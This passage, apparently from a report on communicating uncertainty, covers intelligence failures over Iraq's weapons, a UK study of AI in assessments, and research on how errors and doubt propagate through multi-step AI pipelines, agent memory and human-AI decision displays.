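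Analysts also built conclusions on earlier conclusions, a practice the committee calls "layering". They had judged that the presence of a certain tanker truck might indicate chemical or biological weapons activity. From this they inferred that Iraq might be moving chemical weapons in spring 2002. They then relied largely on that inference to conclude that Iraq had restarted production and was adding to its stockpile. Readers of the estimate saw only the last conclusion. If the truck was there for some other reason, all three conclusions lost most of their support.

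### Curveball

The judgement on biological weapons depended mainly on an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who claimed that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile facilities. The foreign intelligence service that questioned him passed on what he said but would not give the Americans direct access to him. The Pentagon's human intelligence service distributed almost 100 of his reports without trying to establish whether he was truthful, and the official language about the weapons became steadily firmer.

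| Date | How officials described the evidence or the threat |
|---|---|
| December 2000 | "Credible reporting from a single source suggests" production, which analysts "cannot confirm" |
| October 2001 | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three biological agents |
| September 2002 | "We know" that Iraq can produce agents in mobile units |
| October 2002 | Iraq "has" transportable facilities, according to multiple sources |

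Three other people had supplied one report each on mobile facilities. One later took his statement back. American officials had already judged another to be a fabricator, but nobody had recalled his report, so analysts used it again. The phrase "multiple sources" was true, but it hid the analysts' almost total dependence on one man. The commission adds that a steady stream of reports from one source can feel like confirmation, which is a form of double counting.

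The estimate also called Curveball "credible". Analysts apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would think they had found him trustworthy.

A CIA division chief says that in autumn 2002 a representative of the foreign service told him Curveball might be a fabricator. He says he passed this on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed that other sources supported the case. He did not know how much of it depended on Curveball. The doubts never reached Colin Powell, the secretary of state, before he presented claims that relied on Curveball to the United Nations in February 2003. A record of provenance has to link sources to judgements as well as judgements to sources, so that anyone who learns that a source is unreliable can find every judgement that uses it.

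The agencies stated their confidence separately, saying they had "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, but that was not enough. A plainer description of the evidence, such as "almost all of this comes from one man whom we can't question", would have been harder to get wrong, and Powell would have known what to ask.

### What British officials wanted to know about AI

AI gives analysts a new kind of source to describe. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, examines how to describe it. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, and its Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for ministers, commissioned the study.

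Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers reviewed the literature and held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran an election security exercise in which 16 senior officials from across government had to make decisions using invented but technically plausible results from a machine-learning classifier.

The officials questioned the AI's results much more than they would normally question other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with models whose reasoning nobody could interpret, and they wanted support from sources people could check. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They were willing to use its results to start an investigation, but not as the sole basis for high-stakes action.

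A minority of the officials asked how the model had been trained and tested and how it had performed in the past. They led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it. One participant who knew little about AI "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". The officials thought it essential to have an expert in the room, and wanted briefings beforehand.

The research participants generally agreed that most final reports need only state that analysts used AI, since the analysts remain responsible for weighing its errors. If AI had only a minor role, such as helping to corroborate a source, even that statement might distract readers. One interviewee worried that too much detail about a tool could lead readers to give it more weight than other sources. But readers need to know when a conclusion would not hold without the AI result.

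Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations:

- PHIA should write guidance with standard terms for AI's limitations and a threshold for mentioning its use.
- Assessments should be readable without technical knowledge, with details of the system's performance available on request.
- The UK Intelligence Assessment Academy should establish what training analysts need.
- Decision makers and their staff should be offered basic briefings on AI and how agencies test it.
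- Before high-stakes meetings that depend on AI, experts should offer short, optional briefings on its limitations.
- The government should create a formal accreditation programme for AI systems, while each organisation checks whether a system suits a particular problem.

The second recommendation is the most useful for anyone designing a report, because it suits both busy readers and experts. The accreditation programme needs regular retesting. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which 91% of machine-learning models got worse over time, so an old pass may be a poor guide to current performance.

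The proposed method of condensing a model's test results carries more risk. Analysts would reduce several measures to two, the model's accuracy and its past consistency, and then combine those into one "statistical confidence" rating. They would use that rating to help choose both the likelihood term and the confidence rating in the assessment.

Suppose a foreign state runs 1% of 10,000 social media accounts, and a classifier correctly labels 95% of the foreign-run accounts and 95% of the rest. It flags 95 of the 100 foreign-run accounts and 495 of the other 9,900, so only 16% of the flagged accounts are foreign-run. An analyst who bases a rating on the classifier's 95% accuracy could be far too sure that any one flagged account is foreign-run. The analyst needs the 16% figure to judge likelihood, and the classifier's test record to judge confidence in that figure.

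The study is a good guide to what officials asked for, but it doesn't show what would help them, because nobody compared the decisions of officials who received technical details with those of officials who didn't. The exercise involved 16 people and one scenario, and the participants knew they were being observed. Officials' caution may also have changed as AI has become more familiar.

Neither the UK's public guidance of March 2025 nor Directive 203 covers AI in its explanation of likelihood and confidence, though agencies may have internal rules that do. The former analyst in The Cipher Brief suggests asking a language model that has read the same reports for its own probability, then comparing it with the analysts' figure. A large difference would be a good reason to recheck the figure, but agreement would be weak support for it because a false report could have misled both the model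 and the analysts.

### Language models and cyber threat reports

Cyber threat intelligence is a narrower kind of intelligence work that is easier to test because it has known answers. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 extracted four kinds of fact from 350 reports on hacking campaigns. The reports averaged about 3,000 words, whereas earlier tests had mostly used single sentences or short paragraphs. The results below are for the models without worked examples or extra training.

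| Fact to extract | Share of the true answers found | Share of the model's answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking group | 87–89% | 87–89% |
| Campaign (group and start date) | 72–77% | 72–77% |
| Software flaws exploited | 87–90% | 67–72% |
| Method of attack | 74–83% | 53–68% |

A security team relying on these lists would miss at least a tenth of the flaws, and about three in ten of the flaws listed would be wrong. Long reports often mention other groups and earlier attacks, which the models could confuse with the campaign in question. Worked examples and extra training often made the results worse, but extra training raised the share of the attack methods Gemini listed that were right from 68% to 89%.

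To test consistency, the researchers gave each model the same input ten times, at settings meant to keep its answers the same. The ranges for its average scores were at most 2 percentage points wide when it extracted facts from a report, and at most 6 when it answered from memory. These results are steadier than the paper's word "inconsistent" suggests, but an average can hide changes that matter. If a model finds flaw A on Monday and flaw B on Tuesday, its score is the same on both days, but the security team fixes a different flaw.

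The researchers could test calibration only for GPT-4o, using the probabilities it assigned to its own words. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 13 to 28 percentage points, depending on the kind of fact. For campaigns, it was right 72% of the time and the gap was 25 points. The published scores don't show whether it was overconfident or underconfident. Its average confidence for campaigns would be about 97% if it was consistently overconfident and about 47% if it was consistently underconfident.

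The evidence of overconfidence is clearer in another task. After extra training, GPT-4o had to name from memory the flaws that each group had exploited. It named almost none of them, yet the gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 91 points. With accuracy that low, the gap could be that large only if the model was very confident.

All three models date from 2024, and current ones may do much better. An agency could repeat the test on its own reports. It should record which answers change between runs as well as the average score.

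### One assessment, written twice

Here is an invented assessment of the factory, after several rounds of editing have removed the uncertainty.

> The factory is producing missile engines, according to multiple sources. AI analysis of satellite images confirms this.

The version below restores what the analysts knew. It states likelihood and confidence in separate sentences at the start, so a minister with little time can stop reading there.

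> The factory is likely (about 70%) to be making missile engines, but we have low confidence in this judgement. Eleven of our twelve reports come from one engineer, whom none of our officers has met. The twelfth comes from a trader who may have heard the story from him. In satellite images from March to May, software flagged trucks that could carry missile engines. An analyst checked the images and agrees, but the same trucks also carry farm machinery, and in tests last year four in ten of the software's flags were wrong. We have had no information from inside the factory since January. The Energy Department's analysts think it makes water pumps. We would raise our estimate to about 90% if the engineer proves honest and lower it to about 20% if he proves to be lying. We have asked to interview him and expect an answer within two weeks.

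## Passing uncertainty through several AI steps

Many pipelines chain several AI steps. For example, software may transcribe a patient's voicemail, pick out the dose of a drug she mentions, and save it in a record that a language model later summarises. Testing each step separately doesn't show how often the whole chain is right, because that also depends on whether the steps fail on the same cases.

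Suppose three steps each have 90% coverage, meaning the answers a step passes on include the true one in 90% of cases. Out of 1,000 cases, each step misses the true answer in 100.

| Where the errors fall | Cases with at least one miss | Cases where all three steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same case | 300 | 70% |
| Independently | 271 | 72.9% |
| Always on the same cases | 100 | 90% |

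A buyer who knows only that each step covers the truth 90% of the time can't tell where in this range the whole pipeline's coverage falls.

Even when the confidence stated for each step is well calibrated, multiplying the figures can give the wrong chance that all the steps succeed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models that plan and act over many steps, gives an example. Two steps each succeed when the same coin lands heads, and each is correctly given a 50% chance of success. Multiplying the two figures gives a 25% chance that both succeed, but the actual chance is 50%. If the second step succeeded only on tails, its 50% would still be correct, but the two steps would never both succeed.

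The chance that every step is right is the chance that the first is right, multiplied by the chance that the second is right when the first was, and so on. Estimating these chances requires running complete cases through the pipeline and recording which steps fail. When Lin and colleagues did this for agents carrying out simulated household tasks, failures tended to cluster, so multiplying the separate success rates made the agents look less reliable than they were. But steps that fail together are also unlikely to catch each other's mistakes.

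The arithmetic also assumes that nothing corrects an error. An agent that retries a failed search may still reach the right answer, so a test should score the final answer as well as the steps.

### Calibrating the steps together

A pipeline can guarantee 90% coverage overall by dividing the permitted errors among its steps. If each of three steps covers the truth at least 96.7% of the time, their misses can't add up to more than 10%. This works however the errors are related, but it is stricter than necessary when the steps tend to fail on the same cases.

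*PASC* (Kotte, May 2026) calibrates the steps together. Like CARE, the method for finding omissions, it needs a set of cases with known answers. For each case, every step gives the correct answer a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means a worse fit. PASC keeps only the highest score, so a case that scores 0.10, 0.55 and 0.20 at the three steps counts as 0.55.

With 99 such cases and a 90% target, PASC sorts the cases by their highest score, from lowest to highest, and uses the 90th case's score as its threshold. Suppose that score is 0.62. On a new case, each step passes on every answer that scores 0.62 or less. If the new case comes from the same population, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100 cases, so there is at least a 90% chance that its highest score is within the threshold and all three correct answers get through.

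The proof is sound, and the method needs only one threshold. But the steps' scores must be on comparable scales, because a step with generally higher scores will set the threshold for the others and make them pass on more answers than necessary.

Kotte tested PASC on software that finds names in news articles, links each name to an entry in a knowledge base and assigns it a type, such as person or organisation.

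| Target for the whole pipeline | Each step calibrated separately | Permitted errors divided among the steps | PASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.8% | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| 80% | 65.7% | 88.7% | 76.6% |

At the 90% target, PASC had the highest coverage. At the 80% target it fell short, which suggests that the test sentences were harder than those used for calibration. In a simulated six-step pipeline, separate calibration gave about 53% coverage, while PASC stayed near its target.

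These figures are much weaker evidence than the proof. As the paper defines them, the scores in this experiment measure the model's confidence in its own preferred answer, but the theory requires the score of the correct answer. A confident mistake would therefore count as covered. In addition, all the failures at the 90% target came from the fifth of sentences on which the name-finding step was least confident, so the test provides little evidence about errors that build up across steps. A team that wants to use PASC should repeat the test on its own data, scoring the correct answers.

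### Four things a step can pass on

Suppose the speech recogniser in the voicemail example assigns a 40% probability to the patient having said fifteen milligrams a day, 35% to fifty and 25% to sixty.

| What the recogniser passes on | What a later step can do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| "15 mg" | Use the figure or reject it | Nothing extra to store or process |
| "15 mg, 40%" | Ask for a check before using it | Someone has to compare the scores with outcomes |
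| "15 mg 40%, 50 mg 35%, 60 mg 25%" | Change to another reading when new evidence arrives | More processing, and the true dose may not be on the list |
| The three readings, with a link to the recording, its date and any related evidence | Also replay the recording, judge its age and avoid double counting | An agreed format, storage, and rules on who may open the recording |

A later step that receives only "15 mg, 40%" can work out that 15 mg is probably wrong, but not what to replace it with. The full list, with 40% for 15 mg, 35% for 50 mg and 25% for 60 mg, allows a correction. Suppose the next step finds that the pharmacy gave her 25 mg tablets. Pharmacies give these to 80% of patients who take 50 mg a day and 5% of those who take 15 mg or 60 mg. Multiplying each probability by the matching rate gives 0.02 for 15 mg, 0.28 for 50 mg and 0.0125 for 60 mg. Dividing each result by their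 total gives updated probabilities of about 6%, 90% and 4%.

The list can matter even without new evidence. If the patient has a kidney problem that makes more than 20 mg a day unsafe, her dose is within the limit under the most likely reading but above it under the other two, which together have a probability of 60%.

*Solving the problem of cascading errors* (Finkel, Manning and Ng, 2006) proposed an early way to use such alternatives in software that analyses language. Such software usually passed on only the best answer from each step, so mistakes accumulated. The proposed method instead treated the steps as linked random variables and drew samples from them. In the voicemail example, 100 runs would start with "15" about 40 times, "50" about 35 times and "60" about 25 times. Each run would continue through the remaining steps, and about 60 would report an unsafe dose.

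Sampling doesn't require changing the handoff format, since each run passes on an ordinary answer. But 100 samples can take up to 100 times as much computing. Following every combination of alternatives also soon takes a lot of computing, since three steps with five alternatives each produce 125 combinations. Most systems would have to drop the least likely combinations, and they should record how much probability they dropped so that later steps don't treat the shortened list as complete.

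A score or a set of weights is also only as reliable as the estimates behind it. In tests with four models, Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. Averaging over all stages of a task hid overconfidence that appeared late in long tasks.

### The argument about confidence laundering

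*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how uncertainty can be hidden when a step passes on only its choice. An agent might choose between two databases by a narrow margin, then produce the same search command it would have produced if it had been sure. Because the command is complete and correctly formatted, the next step may treat it as more reliable than it is. Shi, Zhang and colleagues call this confidence laundering.

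They argue that adding a score isn't enough, because the right response depends on where the doubt comes from, as with the 5% risk of bleeding in the stroke case. The AI should ask the user about an ambiguous request, but search again if the search results are weak.

Their preferred remedy is to pass on part of the model's internal state, the numbers it computes before it produces any words. The evidence for this is thin. Their main test used one small model, Qwen-1.5B, which answered each question several times. The internal state was a better predictor of how much those answers would disagree than the answer alone, a score or a written description. This shows that the internal state contains information about the model's uncertainty, but the test didn't measure whether the answers were right or whether the next step made better decisions.

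Passing a full set of probabilities through every step of an agent was also still a proposal when Lin and colleagues published their survey in August. None of the agent systems they reviewed did it.

### What LProp measured

In November the same group published a direct test of different handoffs (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *LProp*). One agent read part of the evidence on a question and listed possible answers. A second agent received a package from the first and then new evidence, but never saw the original evidence. In the LProp method, the package contains a weight for each answer and numbers from the model's internal state. A small trained network then adjusts the weights as new evidence arrives.

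The researchers used the model Qwen3-8B and varied the package while keeping the questions and evidence the same. These totals combine their four sets of questions.

| What the second agent received | Correct answers out of 2,306 |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet (the first agent's own answers) | 1,548 |
| Weights only, and the new evidence | 1,625 |
| A short text summary of the first agent's evidence, and the new evidence | 1,716 |
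| Weights and internal numbers (LProp), and the new evidence | 1,751 |

LProp did best on all four sets, but the text summary achieved 83% of LProp's improvement. Text may be the better choice for most buyers. A person can read it, and it can pass between models from different companies. LProp needs access to a model's internal state, which many commercial products don't provide, and has to be retrained when the model changes.

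The result for weights alone depends partly on how the second agent used them. A second agent with a different design, given the same weights and new evidence but none of the first agent's internal numbers, got 1,676 answers right. Weights are therefore more useful than the table suggests, though still less useful than a summary of the evidence behind them.

One example shows why unlikely alternatives are worth keeping. On a statistics question, the first agent gave 92% to answer D and 5% to B, the correct answer. B rose to 77% after the second agent received a worked solution, and to 87% after a check of that solution. The researchers picked this case afterwards as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such recoveries happen.

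The second agent could choose only from answers already on the list. For one set of yes-or-no questions, where the list always contains the right answer, LProp corrected 182 of 291 initial errors. For open questions, where the list came from four attempts by the first agent, it corrected 21 of 267. The open questions may also have been harder, but adjusting the weights cannot fix an error when the right answer is missing from the list.

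LProp also processed less text than the methods it was compared with. One of those, AUQ, stores written explanations of its confidence and reconsiders doubtful decisions. On average, LProp used 61% fewer tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. That count leaves out the resources needed to train LProp and store the internal numbers.

### Stored facts that go out of date

A handoff can also span months, when software stores information that a later step uses. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested two products, mem0 and LangMem, that turn conversations into short stored "facts". In each test conversation, somebody mentioned that an employee called Alice was an administrator. This was true at the time, but she later lost her administrator rights. A language model then used the stored memory to decide whether to grant access that required those rights.

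When the conversation also mentioned the change, both products updated their memory and the model never granted Alice access she shouldn't have had. When the change happened elsewhere, both stored a statement that she had been promoted to administrator, with no sign that it might be out of date. The model then wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem.

The remark was accurate when someone made it, and nobody had lied or tampered with the memory. It became wrong because nobody updated the record when the facts changed, as with the old label on the school in Minab. Keeping the speaker's exact words wouldn't have revealed the change, but the date of the last check would have shown that the remark might be out of date.

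In a related test, Kwon added a note that nobody had verified the stored information. The table shows how often five models wrongly granted access, and how often the note made them refuse to decide when the stored information was correct.

| Model | Wrong grants without the note | Wrong grants with it | Needless referrals when the memory was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 42% |
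| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% |

The note greatly reduced errors for the two Claude models but also led them to make many needless referrals. It did little or nothing to reduce errors for the other three models. A stronger instruction not to trust the memory stopped every wrong grant, but it also made every model refer every correct case. Without other information, a model told to distrust its memory cannot tell good entries from bad ones.

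When three of the models could also check a reliable staff directory for Alice's current rights, they made the right decision every time, without referring any cases. A pipeline that makes important decisions from stored facts should therefore check that they are still current, wherever it can, using a source that doesn't draw on the same memory.

The study is small, and Kwon constructed all of its cases. The results for mem0 and LangMem come from four conversations in each condition, with four requests for each, and the directory was correct by design. They show that this failure can happen, but not how often it happens in real use. Most of the models are also much less capable than the best ones available in late 2026.

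### Summaries of summaries

Software that works on a long task often keeps a running summary. Each time something happens, it writes a new summary from the old one and the latest events. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, November 2026) tested what this method loses compared with going back to the full record.

The test used 56 small text games with hidden rules. Eight agents played each game in turn, one attempt each, and left a 300-character note for the next. A model given a 300-character statement of the rules succeeded almost every time, so the length limit alone couldn't explain a failure. In one version, the agent writing a note saw only the previous note and its own attempt. In another, it also saw the full record of earlier attempts, but the next player still received only the note.

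Here are the average scores for GPT-6.1 Sol in the later attempts, on the ten games where passing notes lost the most.

| What the next agent received | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A note written from the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length, written from the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |

A single agent that played all eight attempts and remembered everything scored 4.24, so writing each note from the full record recovered 70% of the loss. It recovered 82% for GPT-6 Astra and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, each on its own ten worst games. Choosing the worst games probably exaggerates the benefit, but over all 56 games, writing notes this way still recovered 61% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol.

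Asking the writer to list what it had confirmed, what it had ruled out and what remained open did not help (the score was 1.57). Longer notes helped. With 1,500 characters, notes written from earlier notes scored 3.83, apparently because they had room for observations that nobody could yet explain.

The same thing could happen with medical records. A patient might lose one kilogram between each of six visits. Each loss looks trivial, so a running summary may never mention it, and the writer of the sixth summary can't see a trend that would be visible in the six records together.

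A running summary should lose doubts in much the same way as it loses knowledge, because a writer who sees only the previous summary can't restore a "possibly" that an earlier one dropped. This is an inference, since Liu measured only lost knowledge, in games much simpler than a hospital record. If each summary keeps 80% of the doubts in its source, the fifth in a row will contain only 33% of the original doubts (0.8⁵). A fifth summary written from the original record would contain 80%.

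Rewriting a summary from all the records so far takes more reading than adding each new record to the previous summary. Over eight updates with one new record each, adding to the summary requires reading 8 records, while rewriting it every time requires reading 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36. If that is too much, a team could rewrite the summary from all the records only at set intervals or before an important decision.

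### One uncertain dose through three handoffs

The record below follows the voicemail through a pipeline, using the six fields for tracing a handoff. The recogniser passes its readings to a medication checker, which saves its result in the patient's record, and a summariser presents that result to a doctor on 9 June.

| Field | Recogniser to checker | Checker to patient's record | Patient's record to doctor's summary |
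|---|---|---|---|
| Value | "Fifteen", "fifty" or "sixty" milligrams a day | 50, 15 or 60 mg a day | Probably 50 mg a day, possibly 15 or 60 |
| Probability | 15 mg: 40%; 50 mg: 35%; 60 mg: 25% | 50 mg: 90%; 15 mg: 6%; 60 mg: 4% | 50 mg in March: 90%; still 50 mg now: about 81% |
| Age | Call on 3 March | Call on 3 March; tablets dispensed on 20 February | The same dates, now over three months old |
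| Source | Voicemail 4471 | Voicemail 4471 and the pharmacy record | Links to both |
| Dependence | The recogniser had not used the pharmacy record | The two sources are separate | A clinic letter of 10 March copied its dose from this entry |
| Searched but not found | No second mention of the dose in the call | Hospital prescriptions were not available to search | No later message from the patient; hospital prescriptions still not searched |

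The checker can combine the voicemail with the pharmacy record because the dependence field shows that they are separate. Some speech recognisers use a list of expected words to choose between similar sounds. If this one had used the patient's prescriptions, the checker would have counted the same evidence twice, and 90% would have been too high.

The probability falls from 90% to 81% because of the evidence's age, assuming that one patient in ten changes dose within three months (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81). The summariser works from the stored entry, so it doesn't depend on what an earlier summary kept. It could write: "Probably takes 50 mg a day (about 80%), from an unclear voicemail on 3 March. It could be 15 or 60 mg. Not confirmed since."

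If each step had passed on only its best answer, the checker would have received "15 mg". It might have detected that the tablets didn't match, but it would have had no basis for choosing 50 mg over any other dose. If it had missed the mismatch, the doctor would have read "Takes 15 mg a day" and might have raised the dose of a patient who was already taking more than three times that amount.

If the clinic discovers that voicemail 4471 came from another patient with the same name, it can follow the links to find and correct the entry, the summary and the letter of 10 March.

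## Showing uncertainty to the person who decides

In the voicemail example, the doctor's summary says the patient "probably takes 50 mg a day (about 80%)". Keeping the 80% figure through three handoffs helps the patient only if it improves the doctor's decision. In experiments, showing people uncertainty on a screen often changes how confident they feel, but much less often makes their decisions more accurate.

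### When an overcautious AI teaches better than an accurate one

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) tested whether people's own probability judgments improve after they have seen an AI's. In the study, 300 novices judged the chance that a white blood cell in a picture was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They saw the right answer after judging each of the first 100 cells, and an AI's prediction after judging each of the next 100. In the final test they saw neither.

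The same AI, which was right about 94% of the time, made all the predictions. Each group of 100 people saw them in a different form.

| What the group saw | Calibration error before | Change in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original probabilities, too cautious for such an accurate system | 0.063 | Fell by 0.020 |
| Recalibrated probabilities, mostly below 10% or above 90% | 0.062 | No clear change |
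| "Blast" or "non-blast" only | 0.067 | No clear change |

Only the badly calibrated AI, which was too cautious, improved people's calibration. The novices were right only about 70% of the time, yet almost half of their answers were at most 10% or at least 90%. An AI that is right 94% of the time should give figures that extreme, but a novice who copies them will be overconfident. The cautious AI helped because its figures happened to be closer to what a novice's skill justified.

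These participants mostly became less certain about everything. They did not learn which cells were harder to judge, and their resolution and accuracy improved about as much as the other groups' did. A general drop in certainty corrects overconfidence but does not help separate strong cases from weak ones.

The result does not justify understating an AI's confidence to a working doctor. The final test measured what people had learned, not how well they decide with an AI's help. A doctor who compares a risk with a treatment threshold needs an accurate estimate of that risk. The paper also cites earlier work in which people decided more accurately when an AI's probabilities were more extreme. Tempered probabilities may still suit a training course, provided the students know about the change.

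### What people infer from a confident explanation

Language models usually give an answer and an explanation without a probability, so readers have to guess how reliable the answer is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how well people guess. In the study, 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers.

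Model confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' confidence was therefore useful for identifying doubtful answers, but their explanations conveyed little of this information. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

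Plain words of doubt did change people's estimates, which were lower when an explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am sure". The researchers then simulated a better display by keeping only the responses whose wording matched the model's confidence. In that subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

The participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, however. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps someone who can look it up, order a test or ask a colleague, but these participants had only the model's answer and their own knowledge.

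The model's confidence scores would limit even a perfect display of uncertainty. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which a model's scores are well calibrated but its answers are wrong 25% of the time. Withholding enough doubtful answers to cut the error rate to 5% would also discard more than half of the correct ones.

### Scores, shaded words and probability phrases

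A long answer can be sound in one sentence and doubtful in the next, so marking the doubtful parts seems better than giving the whole answer one score. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 graduates who did not work in medicine. Each answered eight hard medical questions with an AI's help, and the AI was wrong on four. They could open links or search the web before deciding.

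| Uncertainty display | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% |
| One score for the whole answer | 66% | 62% |
| A score for each step of the argument | 67% | 65% |
| Shading on doubtful words | 73% | 65% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy or the time people took. Shading made people agree with the AI more often, both when it was right (83% to 89%) and when it was wrong (52% to 57%). This may be because the unshaded words looked as if someone had checked them.

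Shading is also based on how likely the model was to choose a particular word, not on whether the statement is true. If the model was about equally likely to choose "illness" or "disease", the shading may mark either word as doubtful even though both are correct.

The scores for each step also led people to do less outside checking. Although the scores made people less confident in their own answers, the odds that they opened a link fell by 58%, and they searched the web less. They seem to have relied instead on the scores, which came from the same model that wrote the answer. Because each display used a different method of estimating uncertainty, the study can't isolate the effect of the amount of detail.

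Links don't guarantee a useful check either. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments in which access to sources sometimes helped people spot wrong answers, but citations could also raise trust in answers that the sources only weakly supported.

Explaining the AI's uncertainty may add little. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), such an explanation did not change how confident people were in their decisions or how much they said they relied on the AI. People were more confident when the AI's certainty was high, but the low-certainty cases may have been harder.

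Intelligence agencies know that readers attach different numbers to the same probability word. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models also rate such words as more probable than people typically do, with the largest gap for "possible". A model may therefore write "possible" for a higher risk than its reader imagines. Printing the number beside the word avoids this misunderstanding.

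### Lists of possible answers

A prediction set lists every answer the system can't rule out. For a breathless patient it might be "pneumonia or heart failure", and a longer list means more doubt. Developers set the cut-off for inclusion to reach a chosen coverage, such as 90%, much as PASC does.

Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, tested such lists on 600 people. Participants guessed someone's occupation from a photograph shown for one second or from a short biography, or named the emotion in a voice recording. Ordinary 90% lists raised the odds of a right answer by between 6% and 63%, depending on the task and on who was pictured, described or recorded. Someone who gets 60% right unaided would get between 61% and 71% right with a list.

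The comparison group had no AI help, so the experiment doesn't show that a list is better than the AI's single best answer. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) cites earlier work in which lists beat single answers. It also describes a concern that people may do worse if the software forces them to choose from the list. With 90% coverage, up to one list in ten lacks the right answer, and anyone forced to choose from such a list will choose wrongly.

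The lists helped participants most with photographs of younger people, the group on which the model was most accurate. Cresswell and colleagues found that giving every group the same coverage, a common proposal for fairness, widened the gaps between groups on all three tasks.

| Age group in the photograph | Odds of a right answer with ordinary lists, compared with no help | With equal coverage for every group |
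|---|---|---|
| Younger | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Middle | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Older | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Unknown | 1.06 | 0.91 |

To reach equal coverage, the software had to lengthen the lists for the groups that were hardest for it. A list of six occupations contains the right one more often than a list of two, but the reader still has to do most of the work of choosing. The two figures of 0.91 could be due to chance, though the same widening appeared on the other tasks.

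Cresswell and colleagues recommend giving groups lists of equal length instead. That could help with photographs, but lists for the harder groups would then omit the right answer more often. In medicine, leaving out the right diagnosis could do more harm than a long list, so a hospital should test both approaches on its own decisions.

Long lists can also distract. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared prediction sets for cervical cells with labels from several experts. The sets reliably included the true class but often added unlikely ones. A doctor who sees an unlikely but serious diagnosis on such a list might order an unnecessary test.

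### When the software declines to answer

Deferral is supposed to protect people from an AI's worst predictions. Developers usually estimate its benefit by simulation, assuming that a person who gets no prediction decides as if there were no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states.

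The clinicians read real cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A patient could have more than one of these. Each clinician handled three cases alone and then six with AI predictions. For roughly half of the clinicians, the software hid its wrong predictions and displayed "the model defers to you". The results below cover the conditions the software had marked for deferral, nearly all of which it had predicted wrongly.

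| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| The deferral notice | 55% | 42% | 41% |

The notice was better than a wrong prediction because it prevented needless treatments without noticeably increasing the number of needed treatments that clinicians missed. But clinicians who saw it missed more needed treatments than those working without AI. Some may have read "defers" as "found nothing", although all had ticked a box confirming that the AI's prediction could be positive or negative when it deferred. The predictions displayed for other conditions may also have drawn their attention.

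Clinicians always worked through the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of the difference between working alone and working with AI. It can't explain the difference between the two AI groups, because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random. The system in this study used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, so a real product would probably do worse.

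The notice would probably be clearer if it read "Heart failure: not assessed. This is not a negative result," but the study didn't test this wording.

### Who bears the cost of deferral

The notice seems to have affected clinicians more if they had never used a decision support tool at work. Among these 181 clinicians, the share of needed treatments missed was 13 percentage points higher with the notice than without AI, compared with 2 points higher among the 78 who had used such a tool. Experience might explain the difference, but the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to compare such groups reliably.

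Deferral can also affect patients unequally. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, analyse deferral under UK law, using lending and predictions of reoffending as examples. Predictions tend to be more uncertain for groups with little training data. A single cut-off for uncertainty therefore sends more people from those groups to an unaided human decision, which may be slower and less consistent.

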